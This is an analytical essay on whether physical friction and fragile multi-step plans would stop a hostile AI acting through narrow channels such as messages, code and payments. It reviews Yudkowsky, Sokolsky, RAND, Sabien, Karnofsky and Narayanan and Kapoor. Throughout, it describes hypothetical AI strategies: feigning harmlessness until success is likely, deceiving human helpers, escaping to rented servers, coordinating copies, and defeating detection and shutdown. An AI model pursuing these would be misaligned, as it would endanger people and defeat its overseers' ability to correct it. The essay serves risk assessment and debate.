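# Do friction and fragile plans make an AI catastrophe through narrow channels unlikely?

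## The objection and its premises

Some AI risk researchers hold that a system far more capable than people could destroy humanity, or permanently overpower it, even if the system could only send messages, run software and pay for things. A common objection is that a plan relying on such means would probably fail, because it has to pass through many stages and many other people's hands, and any stage can go wrong or give the plan away. If the objection is sound, limits on what an AI can reach protect people even from a very capable and hostile system; otherwise, those limits provide less safety than they seem to.

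Much of the argument goes back to a scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an AI that gains access to the internet, orders biological material from commercial suppliers, and bribes or persuades someone to do the laboratory work without their knowing that an AI is behind the request. The work produces simple molecular machinery that builds better machinery, which spreads across the planet and kills everyone at the same moment.

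Yudkowsky called this story a "lower-bound model", meaning that it described the least a sufficiently capable system could do and that a real one might find something better. The story illustrates his more general claim that such a system, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little trouble becoming independent of human infrastructure. Critics nevertheless attacked the story itself. In *Contra EY*, for example, Sokolsky (2022) broke it into engineering stages and asked how an AI could get through them without trial and error.

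### The basic terms

A narrow channel is a limited means of acting on the world, such as sending text, running code or placing orders, with no direct control of machines, territory or armed force. "Narrow" describes the kind of action, not how far its effects may reach. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that an AI with an internet connection could pay, trick, blackmail or simply ask people to act for it, much as some crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to take down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry,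 even though the attackers could not physically touch anything here.

Both comparisons make it hard to dismiss the threat just because the AI has no body, but they are weaker evidence that an attack would work. The crime boss had an organisation before he went to prison, and its members knew whom they were working for. The AI in the emailed-order scenario starts with no organisation and no helpers who know whom they are working for. Everything it wants done in the physical world depends on suppliers, couriers and helpers with their own habits and schedules.

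That dependence is one source of friction, which is anything that makes a plan slower, more expensive or less reliable in practice than on paper, such as a late delivery, a failed experiment or a helper who loses interest. Even firm believers in the danger accept that friction would limit a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that treats human extinction as the expected result of building such a system with anything like present methods, concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours could not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times as fast. Tests would still take time, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make a trip to the shops a hundred times shorter. MIRI's answer is that a fast thinker would plan more carefully and simulate more, as the designers of space probes do, and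 so need fewer tests. The disagreement is therefore over how much friction intelligence can remove, a question of degree that is much harder to settle by reasoning alone than a yes-or-no question would be.

A step is an action or condition that must succeed before the plan can go on. In the emailed-order scenario, the AI must get online, have something to offer, arrive at a design that works, and find a supplier willing to ship and a person willing to help. The number of steps depends on how finely a critic divides the scenario, and a finer division makes the plan look longer and less probable. Whether the chances of the steps can then be multiplied is a separate problem. Plan fragility, the degree to which one failed or detected step ruins the whole plan, often matters more than the number of steps. For example, keeping a second supplier in reserve gives the planner more to arrange but makes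 the plan less fragile.

A defender is anyone who could notice or stop a plan, such as a developer, company, government or private individual. Detection means that a defender notices a step in the plan and recognises it as a threat. Intervention means that a defender stops the plan or makes it less likely to succeed.

People in this debate often assume that noticing something wrong means identifying the threat, and that identifying the threat means being able to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that intelligence agencies in the story spot Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, so any response will target the wrong people. Kraus finds it implausible that nobody would suspect an AI by the time systems that strong exist. Even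 if people identify the threat correctly, they may not be able to stop it. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having a warning sign is very different from having something to do about it.

The term "irreversible catastrophe" needs the most careful definition, because the choice of endpoint changes the length of the plan. It means an outcome after which people cannot regain control of their own future. This includes extinction and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", which Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) list among the risks of rapid AI progress.

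The best-known attempt to work through the practical obstacles considered only human extinction, not global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and concluded that causing extinction by any of these routes would be immensely challenging, though they could not rule it out. An AI would fail unless it had extinction as an objective, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and kept going after the people who maintained it had gone.

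The last of those requirements exists only because the team asked about extinction. After society had collapsed, the AI would have to pursue survivors who had isolated themselves in remote places. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could carry out the rest of its plan over any period it liked. This reply is fair, but it assumes that control has already been lost, and the practical objection is mostly about how an AI would get that far. It does show that evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone cannot simply be treated as evidence about how hard it is to take over.

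### From difficulty to safety

With the terms in place, the objection has four premises.

1. To cause an irreversible catastrophe through narrow channels, an AI needs a plan with many steps.
2. Each step can fail.
3. Each step leaves something that a defender can notice.
4. Defenders act on what they notice, early enough and firmly enough to stop the plan.

Therefore the AI is unlikely to succeed.

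The argument assumes, for the sake of discussion, that a hostile and very capable AI exists. Whether anyone will build one, and whether it would have hostile aims, are separate questions. Kraus also separates an AI's goals from its chances of success. One of his three open questions is how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, and another is whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The Scientific American article separates the two less clearly. Vermeer says that his team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, but the first requirement he lists is an objective, which concerns whether it would try.

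Many people who raise the objection stop after the second premise. They describe the laboratory work, the supply problems and the unreliable helpers, and conclude that people are fairly safe. That conclusion does not follow. A plan with many steps that can each fail is difficult, but we cannot infer from this what happens after a failure.

A phone with a four-digit code illustrates premises 3 and 4 of the argument about AI. A single guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. If the phone allows unlimited guesses, a thief who enters one code every five seconds will have tried them all in about fourteen hours. If it locks permanently after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance of getting in is three in 10,000. The code is equally hard to guess on both phones, but the second is safe because it registers each wrong guess (premise 3) and responds to it (premise 4). A phone that counted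 wrong guesses but never locked would satisfy only premise 3, and the thief could still keep guessing until he got in.

The telephone illustration makes defenders look more reliable than they are, because people can mistake a failed attempt for something harmless or argue about how to respond, and a telephone cannot. It also understates the sceptics' case, because an AI may lose something irreplaceable in a failed step, such as its only willing helper, and then the plan ends without any defender acting. Difficulty alone can therefore give some protection where a plan is fragile and its resources are scarce. Against an opponent that can start again, the protection has to come from people who notice and act.

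Kraus gives a recent version of the argument that does include defenders. He writes that each obstacle in Sable's path is also an opportunity to make a takeover harder. Researchers could take more care over warning signs, companies could tighten the security around their models, and biological laboratories could tighten their own security. His examples establish that defenders would have opportunities to intervene. This supports a weaker claim than premise 4, because whether defenders would take those opportunities depends on what companies and governments would actually do.

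Yudkowsky himself assumes that failures attract attention. *AGI Ruin* argues that the makers of a friendly AI could not train it for an enormous task by letting it fail a thousand times in the real world, "because people will notice". If so, people would presumably also notice a hostile AI that failed a thousand times at a task of the same size. His position therefore has to be that a sufficiently capable system would get the visible part right almost at once, or that its failures would look unremarkable. A critic who has a less capable system in mind will naturally find the scenario absurd.

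### One attempt, or any attempt

Opponents of the objection make three main replies. An AI can wait, and give no sign of hostility until its chances are good. It can try many times, in sequence or in parallel. And it needs only one attempt to succeed, so defenders must stop every attempt that would otherwise work.

MIRI combines all of these in one paragraph, which describes a superintelligence that makes itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike, prepares many approaches at once if it needs to, and wins if any of them works. An AI might also wait because it expects to fail. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), assumes that an AI will attempt a takeover only if it estimates, with reasonable accuracy, that the attempt has some realistic chance of success. An AI that shared the sceptics' view of its prospects would therefore do nothing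 for the time being, so a quiet period would be equally consistent with a safe AI and with one waiting for better odds.

Waiting and trying many times are harder to combine than that paragraph suggests. An AI that waits does little that defenders could notice, but repeated attempts leave evidence, and each failure may teach defenders something. The two strategies are compatible only if preparation and failure are both hard to recognise, so the combined reply depends on rejecting premise 3.

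Some opponents reject premise 4 more directly. MIRI argues that recognising a dangerous system does not make it safe, because a cautious project may halt while incautious ones carry on, and because shutting AI down becomes more costly as economies come to rely on it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the response to earlier signs of AI misbehaviour "a collective shrug". If they are right about that, the objection fails even where every step is hard and visible.

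A critic who shows that the emailed-order plan would break down has refuted only that plan. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the Sable story "isn't a prediction", and in *Why did you pick this setup?* that it follows one arbitrary route among many with the same endpoint. They can reasonably say this, but if the argument doesn't depend on any particular story, the stories can't show that many workable routes exist. That claim needs other support. The routes might all share the same few obstacles, such as a long period of relying on human labour, in which case having many of them would help the AI very little.

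Much of the quarrel comes from confusing "unlikely on any one attempt" with "unlikely ever". Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and that attempts are independent. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63 per cent. Now suppose that after each failure defenders have an even chance of shutting the whole effort down for good. Each attempt is as difficult as before, but most such efforts end after one or two tries, and the chance that the AI ever succeeds falls to about 2 per cent, however many times it is willing to try. Vermeer's judgement that every extinction scenario would be immensely challenging and MIRI's remark that only one approach needs to work can therefore both be true.

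The illustration assumes that the 1 per cent chance stays fixed, which no participant in the debate believes. Waiting is attractive to an AI because its chances might improve as it gains skill, access and trust, while defenders hope to lower those chances by using the same months to prepare.

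## The sceptical case: physical work takes time and leaves traces

A narrow channel carries text, code and money. Everything else an attack needs, such as a machine, a cell culture or a building with a power supply, has to come from workshops and laboratories that work at their own pace and employ people who may wonder what they are making. Sceptics make their best arguments from this dependence on physical work. They accept that an AI might think far better and faster than people do, but argue that the physical work would still make the plan slow.

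### How long invention takes

In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky counts four engineering stages in the emailed-order plan: designing proteins that can act as a microscopic factory, adapting them to what commercial suppliers can make, designing a self-replicating organism for the factory to build, and carrying out the attack. He expects each to need trial and error, as human inventions always have.

Sokolsky uses history to estimate roughly how long that trial and error would take. Engineers have sometimes worked very quickly when they could build on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna had a first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Sokolsky finds much longer delays where inventors had little to build on: 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-manufactured aeroplane,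 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, and 63 years from an early submarine to one that sank a warship. He thinks a protein factory would be as new as the first aeroplane was, and he predicts that an AGI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

Some of the figures measure the time until a product became common or cheap, which an attacker would not have to wait for. Digital photography, for example, took about 30 years to overtake film on cost and quality, but digital cameras worked long before then. One commenter on *Contra EY* argued that the count should start when people begin working deliberately on a problem, since nobody was trying very hard to build submarines during much of those 63 years. By that rule, the atomic bomb took about three years, from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942.

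Messenger RNA vaccines are one of Sokolsky's fastest cases and also one of his slowest. By his count, 36 years passed between the first laboratory synthesis and a mass-produced vaccine, but Moderna needed only 45 days at the end because the groundwork was already there. How long an AI would need therefore depends on how much groundwork exists when it starts, and people add to that every year. Sokolsky wrote in 2022 and expected AGI around 2040, which would leave 18 years of ordinary progress in biology and robotics before his 30-year estimate starts. His examples are good evidence against a plan that takes days, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of years.

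He anticipates the reply that an AI is not a human inventor, and grants that it might outthink all of humanity, work around the clock and avoid having to coordinate thousands of researchers. But he also cites a study by Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research effort behind computer chips had grown 18-fold since 1971 while chip density kept improving at a steady rate. If each advance takes more effort than the last, suddenly adding many artificial researchers would achieve less than one might expect from their number. It could still achieve a good deal, because the extra effort kept chips improving for decades, even though experiments in that field are slow and expensive.

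### What an AI could work out in advance

A better thinker should need fewer experiments. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2020 predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier system. Critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve this problem without enormous computers.

*Contra EY* points out that AlphaFold 2 gave only one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape with their surroundings, and that it did not handle proteins that were joined together or had metals and other molecules attached. Sokolsky concluded that an AI would have to spend decades managing laboratory experiments to fill the gaps. A commenter replied that he was treating a very new technology as though it had stopped improving. The commenter was right that it would keep improving. AlphaFold 3, which appeared in 2024, predicts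 many of these combinations. But predicting how a given set of molecules fits together is still much easier than inventing a set that works as a factory.

Sokolsky also doubts that an AI could replace experiments with simulation. His argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how the computing a problem requires grows with its size. For many problems, every known method of finding an exact answer becomes too slow to be practical at large sizes, and more intelligence does not obviously help. If simulating new molecular machinery is such a problem, an AI could not finish a design by calculation alone.

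This argument is weaker than it appears because it concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and an engineer can choose easier ones. The commenter who defended AlphaFold suggested that an AI would avoid proteins it could not predict and build from simple, well-understood parts, even if that made the design more complicated. Theorists have shown that simplified versions of protein folding are hard in the formal sense, yet AlphaFold predicts a great many structures well.

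No amount of computing can supply a measurement that nobody has taken. A program can master Go by playing against itself because the rules fully describe the game. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a living cell, or for how a particular supplier's equipment will handle an unfamiliar order. An AI that reasons very well from existing data may still have to test whether its plan works. Better prediction reduces the number of experiments needed, but not obviously to zero. Yudkowsky's scenario requires that number to be very small and Sokolsky's requires it to be large, but neither of them has a way to estimate it.

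An AI might also save time by running experiments in parallel, but only where the tests don't depend on one another. Suppose it has 100 candidate designs and each test takes two weeks. Testing them one after another could take almost four years, while testing them all at once takes two weeks. If the work instead requires ten rounds, each depending on the results of the last, it will take at least 20 weeks however many laboratories take part. Parallel testing also needs just as much material and labour, probably spread across more laboratories, which means involving more people who might notice something.

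### Other people's hands and factories

Sokolsky uses an old essay about making a pencil to illustrate how much an AI would depend on human labour. A pencil needs timber, graphite, rubber, lacquer and metal, as well as the equipment that extracts and moves them. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to replace the whole network of labour behind every product it relied on.

*Contra EY* quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, on whether an AI could take over existing factories. The commenter says that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated one makes a specific set of products, needs physical adjustment before it can make anything else, and relies on workers to load materials, move unfinished goods between lines and test or assemble the results. An AI that broke into the factory's computers would control only part of what happens there. If it bought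 the factory or outbid the other customers, it would not need to break in, but the factory would still have to be refitted.

The same commenter also says that making a new computer chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks from raw material to finished product, even in a plant that already has the right machines. Customers rarely notice the delay because the plants run continuously. The commenter could easily imagine a superintelligence shortening the cycle, and asked whether it could get down to ten weeks or to one. Either would require faster machines, which somebody would first have to design, build and install.

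These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could quickly become self-sufficient, but it might not need to. One reply to the pencil example is that making a few copies of a special object can be far easier than building an industry to mass-produce it. An AI that had gained power over people could also keep the miners, drivers and electricians at work. Self-sufficiency matters to an AI that wants humans gone, or that fears what they will do when they find out. Sokolsky warns that a failed attack would send people "berserk" against every machine capable of running the AI.

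This constraint doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Sokolsky considers several ways such an AI might try to destroy humanity, including provoking a nuclear war, and argues that each is either something people could already do without AI, so AI raises the risk only somewhat, or something that needs new technology and therefore decades of research.

I*Somewhat* is doing too much work there.

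People have had some of these means of killing everyone for decades, and humanity has survived partly because hardly anyone wanted to use them. A commenter on *Contra EY* wrote that if a nation state were firmly set on killing everyone this way, his worry would rise by much more than "somewhat". People's lack of motive, which is separate from any engineering difficulty, would not protect them from an AI with that aim.

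Relying on human helpers also creates weaknesses. An AI that needs many followers may have to work through a human leader, and its plan would then depend on that person's loyalty and competence. If it pays its helpers, the authorities can freeze the accounts. Robots would ease the problem, but those Sokolsky described in 2022 followed prepared courses and ran for about 90 minutes on a battery. That part of his case will weaken as robots improve. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, RAND raises the possibility that millions of widely used robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If so, the narrow channel would let the AI act physically through robots that other people had already built and paid for.

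### A laboratory test with novices

Much of this argument concerns hypothetical AI systems, but researchers can already test whether good written advice enables an unskilled person to do skilled physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

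Nobody taught either group how to do the work. Participants received a goal for each task, had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

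So few people finished that it is hard to judge the size of any benefit from the comparison. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with language models also tended to get further, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

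Judging by the participants' records, the language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for a task that required more detailed design. Participants with access to the models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show hand movements that are difficult to describe in writing.

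The trial supports the sceptics. The models had scored well on written biology tests, but participants could not easily turn the models' text answers into laboratory work. Participants also worked under easier conditions than real plotters would, because they were given a laboratory, placed no suspicious orders and had nothing to hide.

In other respects it was harder. The novices decided what to ask, whereas an AI with its own plan would direct the work and could look for an experienced technician or a commercial laboratory. A low success rate also matters less to someone who can recruit widely. For example, if each randomly chosen novice had a 5.2 per cent chance of completing the core tasks, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so would be about 93 per cent. But the AI would then need laboratory places for 50 beginners for eight weeks, and none of them could tell anyone who might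 report it.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used the models of that summer, so it cannot show how much a later model would help. It also cannot show whether the difficulty lies mainly in the models' mistakes, which better training might correct, or in manual skill, which people learn by practice.

### Speed or secrecy

Several of the replies to the sceptics suggest ways to speed up the plan that would also make it easier to detect. Parallel experiments use more laboratories, and a large pool of recruits includes more people who may talk. One commenter on *Contra EY* wrote that an AI with willing human cooperation could probably do research much faster than people can, but that a need for secrecy might be a big constraint.

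An AI could try to escape the dilemma by working openly while lying about the purpose of the work, as Sokolsky expects. In his forecast, the AGI spends decades persuading people to hand over their supply chains and run complicated experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and destroys humanity once it no longer needs people's help. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the speed, and hopes the extra decades would let people manage the AI's dealings with the physical world more carefully. But he thinks Yudkowsky's predictions will probably come true in the long run, so his essay is not a reason to dismiss the risk.

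Physical work can leave many traces without anyone understanding them. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb, though Soviet spies inside the project found out. The project also had a wartime government to guard its sites and punish leaks, which an AI working through narrow channels would lack.

Many activities that an attacker would need also have innocent uses, which makes an attack harder to recognise. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said its systems had blocked a request for help with a research proposal on making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also contribute to better vaccines. The company saw the proposal and could refuse on suspicion, whereas a supplier who receives an order for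 ordinary laboratory goods has much less information.

Sokolsky ends by asking people who fear a rapid takeover to work out the engineering in detail. One commenter, who doubted that humanity would last a year after the arrival of an AGI that could plan as well as an accountant, promised to do so but apparently deactivated their account before publishing anything. Another saw little point in trying, because a real attack would probably combine many methods, none certain to work alone. The difficulty remained in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its approach to safety, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times.

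### RAND's three routes to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Vermeer's team at RAND, supplied some of that detail from the sceptical side. It reached a different conclusion on each of the three routes it examined, and people who cite it simply as a finding that AI is unlikely to kill everyone leave out those differences.

The team was most confident about nuclear war. Its report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". One reason is that strict safeguards protect the launch systems. Another, which Vermeer explains in Scientific American, is that people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland and the fires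 would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports a study in the Lancet that treats both malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones.

The team could not decide whether an engineered disease was likely to cause extinction, and would not rule it out. According to Scientific American, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also need human help or very capable robots for the physical work. As people died, the power stations and data centres it ran on would almost certainly shut down, so it might not last long enough to pursue the survivors.

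The third route, deliberate heating of the planet, came closest to refuting the team's own hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable, but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Production on that scale would be far more visible than an emailed order. It would need a large part of the chemical industry, and the AI would have to hide its purpose from international monitors throughout.

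The team treated the routes mainly one at a time, which probably overstates the difficulty. It recognised that an attacker might combine them, and that a disease would not need to be quite as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. But an AI that used both would still need access to the weapons and a way to make and spread the disease.

Some obstacles, including the need to pursue survivors, apply to extinction but not to the less strict outcome of an irreversible loss of control. The world has too few warheads to kill everyone, but an AI seeking control would not need to do that, and it might still have human workers. It would still need power over important physical systems, and it would still have to persuade people to help and conceal its actions for long enough. Those two requirements are the most relevant to narrow channels.

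Critics of the study argue that conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The Netherlands, with about nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after an air raid on Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand. The example shows that taking control can require far less destruction than extinction does, but the Dutch also faced an invading army, which an AI with only narrow channels does not have. The critics also argue that an AI already in control need not hurry, but having time after taking control would not help it gain control in the first place.

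The Los Angeles Times quotes the team's report as saying that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", and notes that this could change if AI models became part of the decision chain for those weapons or gained unauthorised access to the systems. Governments could choose to make the first change, and the AI would then have no safeguard to defeat at that step.

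## The opposing case: access is given freely and warnings are not acted on

Businesses, like governments, could give an AI access that it would struggle to win by force. They do so on a small scale whenever they connect an AI system to their email, databases or payment accounts. People who think friction protects very little expect this to continue. They think an AI would skip many of the hard steps because its users would do them for it, and that those users would be very reluctant to withdraw the access after a warning.

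### Handing over the keys

Duncan Sabien claims in *Takeover Not Required* that superintelligent systems will probably end up running important parts of the economy without any hostile act. (MIRI published the essay, but it speaks only for its author.) Sabien writes that humans "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and will then miss whatever brief chance they have to take them back.

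People give AI systems access because the systems are useful. In 2016, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. A saving like that soon becomes standard, and engineers design the next system assuming the AI will be there. Early safety researchers argued about how strictly developers would isolate a powerful AI, and hardly imagined that anyone would give one free access to the open internet. Developers now routinely let their models write and run code, often with little supervision, and customers rush to connect them to every tool they have. Since people want the best system they can afford, Sabien infers that the first AI able to threaten everybody will probably already be running much of the economy.

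That inference overlooks the period before any customer has the strongest system, when it exists inside its developer's offices and the developer could hold it back. But this may only delay the handover. Sabien notes that AI makes it cheaper to switch between products, so a company that has already connected last year's model might need to do little more than accept an update.

Competition discourages checking an AI's advice. Sabien imagines two investment firms with equally good AI advisers. One employs a team to work out why its AI recommends each trade, while the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AIs reliably outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can complete hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Checking also becomes less informative as the AI improves. A chess novice cannot see why a grandmaster moved a piece, and people who ask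 a superintelligence to cure cancer should expect a plan they cannot entirely follow.

By the time people want to shut such a system down, they depend on it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a minute when people could voluntarily dim their lights. Sabien admits that a tribute is a weaker motive than survival. But a shutdown to prevent a catastrophe would also require leaders who distrust one another to agree that the threat was real.

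Sabien uses the example of a hospital to show how the harm from shutting down AI grows over time. If the hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI means letting another 100 patients a week die, even though everyone recently thought saving 100 was normal. Sabien accepts that people could physically switch off the servers, but calls "We can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", because no institution could get agreement in time.

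### Noticing a threat and stopping it

Sabien can grant that every step of the emailed-order plan is hard because, in Sabien's view, an AI will have more than a narrow channel by the time it is dangerous. The essay explicitly sets aside how an AI limited to sending and receiving text might escape and build its own base. Sabien and Sokolsky could therefore both be right, since a narrow channel might protect people while it stays narrow but might not stay narrow for long.

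Sabien can also grant that defenders will detect the threat. Anyone who understands the evidence can detect it, but intervening requires the consent of whoever controls the system, and that person must accept losing whatever the system was doing. A single executive may be able to decide if the system is one company's new product, but if thousands of firms in many countries rely on it, defenders have to persuade many people, some of whom will have good reasons to doubt the warning.

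Governments sometimes accept severe disruption quickly to deal with a danger. In March 2020, many closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks, without worldwide agreement and despite fierce opposition. By then, however, hospitals were filling with COVID-19 patients and the virus had spread around the world. The precedent is much more encouraging for dangers that cause visible harm while there is still time to respond than for an AI whose first unmistakable act of hostility comes when it is already hard to remove.

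### Hundreds of millions of ordinary workers

Sabien's argument concerns superintelligence, but Karnofsky's, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, requires only very large numbers of AIs with roughly human abilities. He supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

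Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the developer could still run about 30 million of them. They could earn money, do research, recruit allies and rent property, all of which people already know how to do. Karnofsky calls this "a civilization-level problem" even if no single copy is smarter than a talented human.

Karnofsky's version removes what Sokolsky thought was the slowest part of the plan, inventing molecular machinery before the AI had any power of its own. It still requires physical work. People could unplug the servers, which Karnofsky concedes would make things harder for the AIs. He therefore expects them to want a headquarters, perhaps land and buildings that human allies officially own, where they could run computers safely and eventually make robots or weapons. Someone would have to build that headquarters, supply it with power and keep its purpose secret.

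Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate against people. He uses this assumption to dismiss the hope that many companies and governments with their own AIs would keep one another in check. If the systems all take the same side, it hardly matters who owns them. But if even some of them stay loyal to people, a population of hundreds of millions would include a great many that could report the others.

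He expects a few systems to be caught stealing or lying, but he doesn't expect the world to give up AI over it. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. But governments have crushed many revolts because someone revealed the plans. Copies of one AI might keep secrets better than human rebels, but unless they all reached the same decision independently, they would have to communicate, and defenders might read the messages.

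Karnofsky would still worry if the number of AIs were kept small, because a single escaped copy could rent or break into enough servers to multiply, while looking to outsiders like people running a trading business. That route depends on a narrow channel, though, because the first copy would have to find money, computers and helpers before it had many other copies to help it.

### The case for slow adoption

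In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to hand over much less to AI, and much later. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from the changes people must make before they benefit. Those changes can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings and retrained workers. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

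Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on statistical methods several decades old. They argue that an AI "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" before it was given more responsibility. A robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

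One of their own examples fits this argument poorly. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. This failure is a reason for hospitals to be cautious, but they discovered the fault only after they had started using the tool.

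Narayanan and Kapoor concede a good deal to Sabien on competition. They write that if a person had to approve every AI decision, either the reviewer would end up approving decisions without scrutiny or the arrangement would be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer regular audits, live monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and mechanisms that stop it automatically.

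Their discussion of trading suggests a good answer to Sabien's two firms. After the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The decision to stop is made beforehand, so nobody has to persuade anyone during the crisis. But a circuit breaker needs a measurable sign of trouble, and an AI that behaved well while it gathered influence would not show one.

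Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that the careless firm usually wins. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety helped to cause those failures. In social media, by contrast, competition encouraged companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is so hard to prove what harm the algorithms do. A hostile AI that concealed its aims would be closer to the social media case, since its customers would see only good results.

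Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to test it. This is reasonable if the testers and their tools can keep up with the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, because they expect people assisted by AI to remain about as capable as any AI alone. Sabien's argument is about a system that has become more capable than people assisted by AI.

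### Who sets the pace

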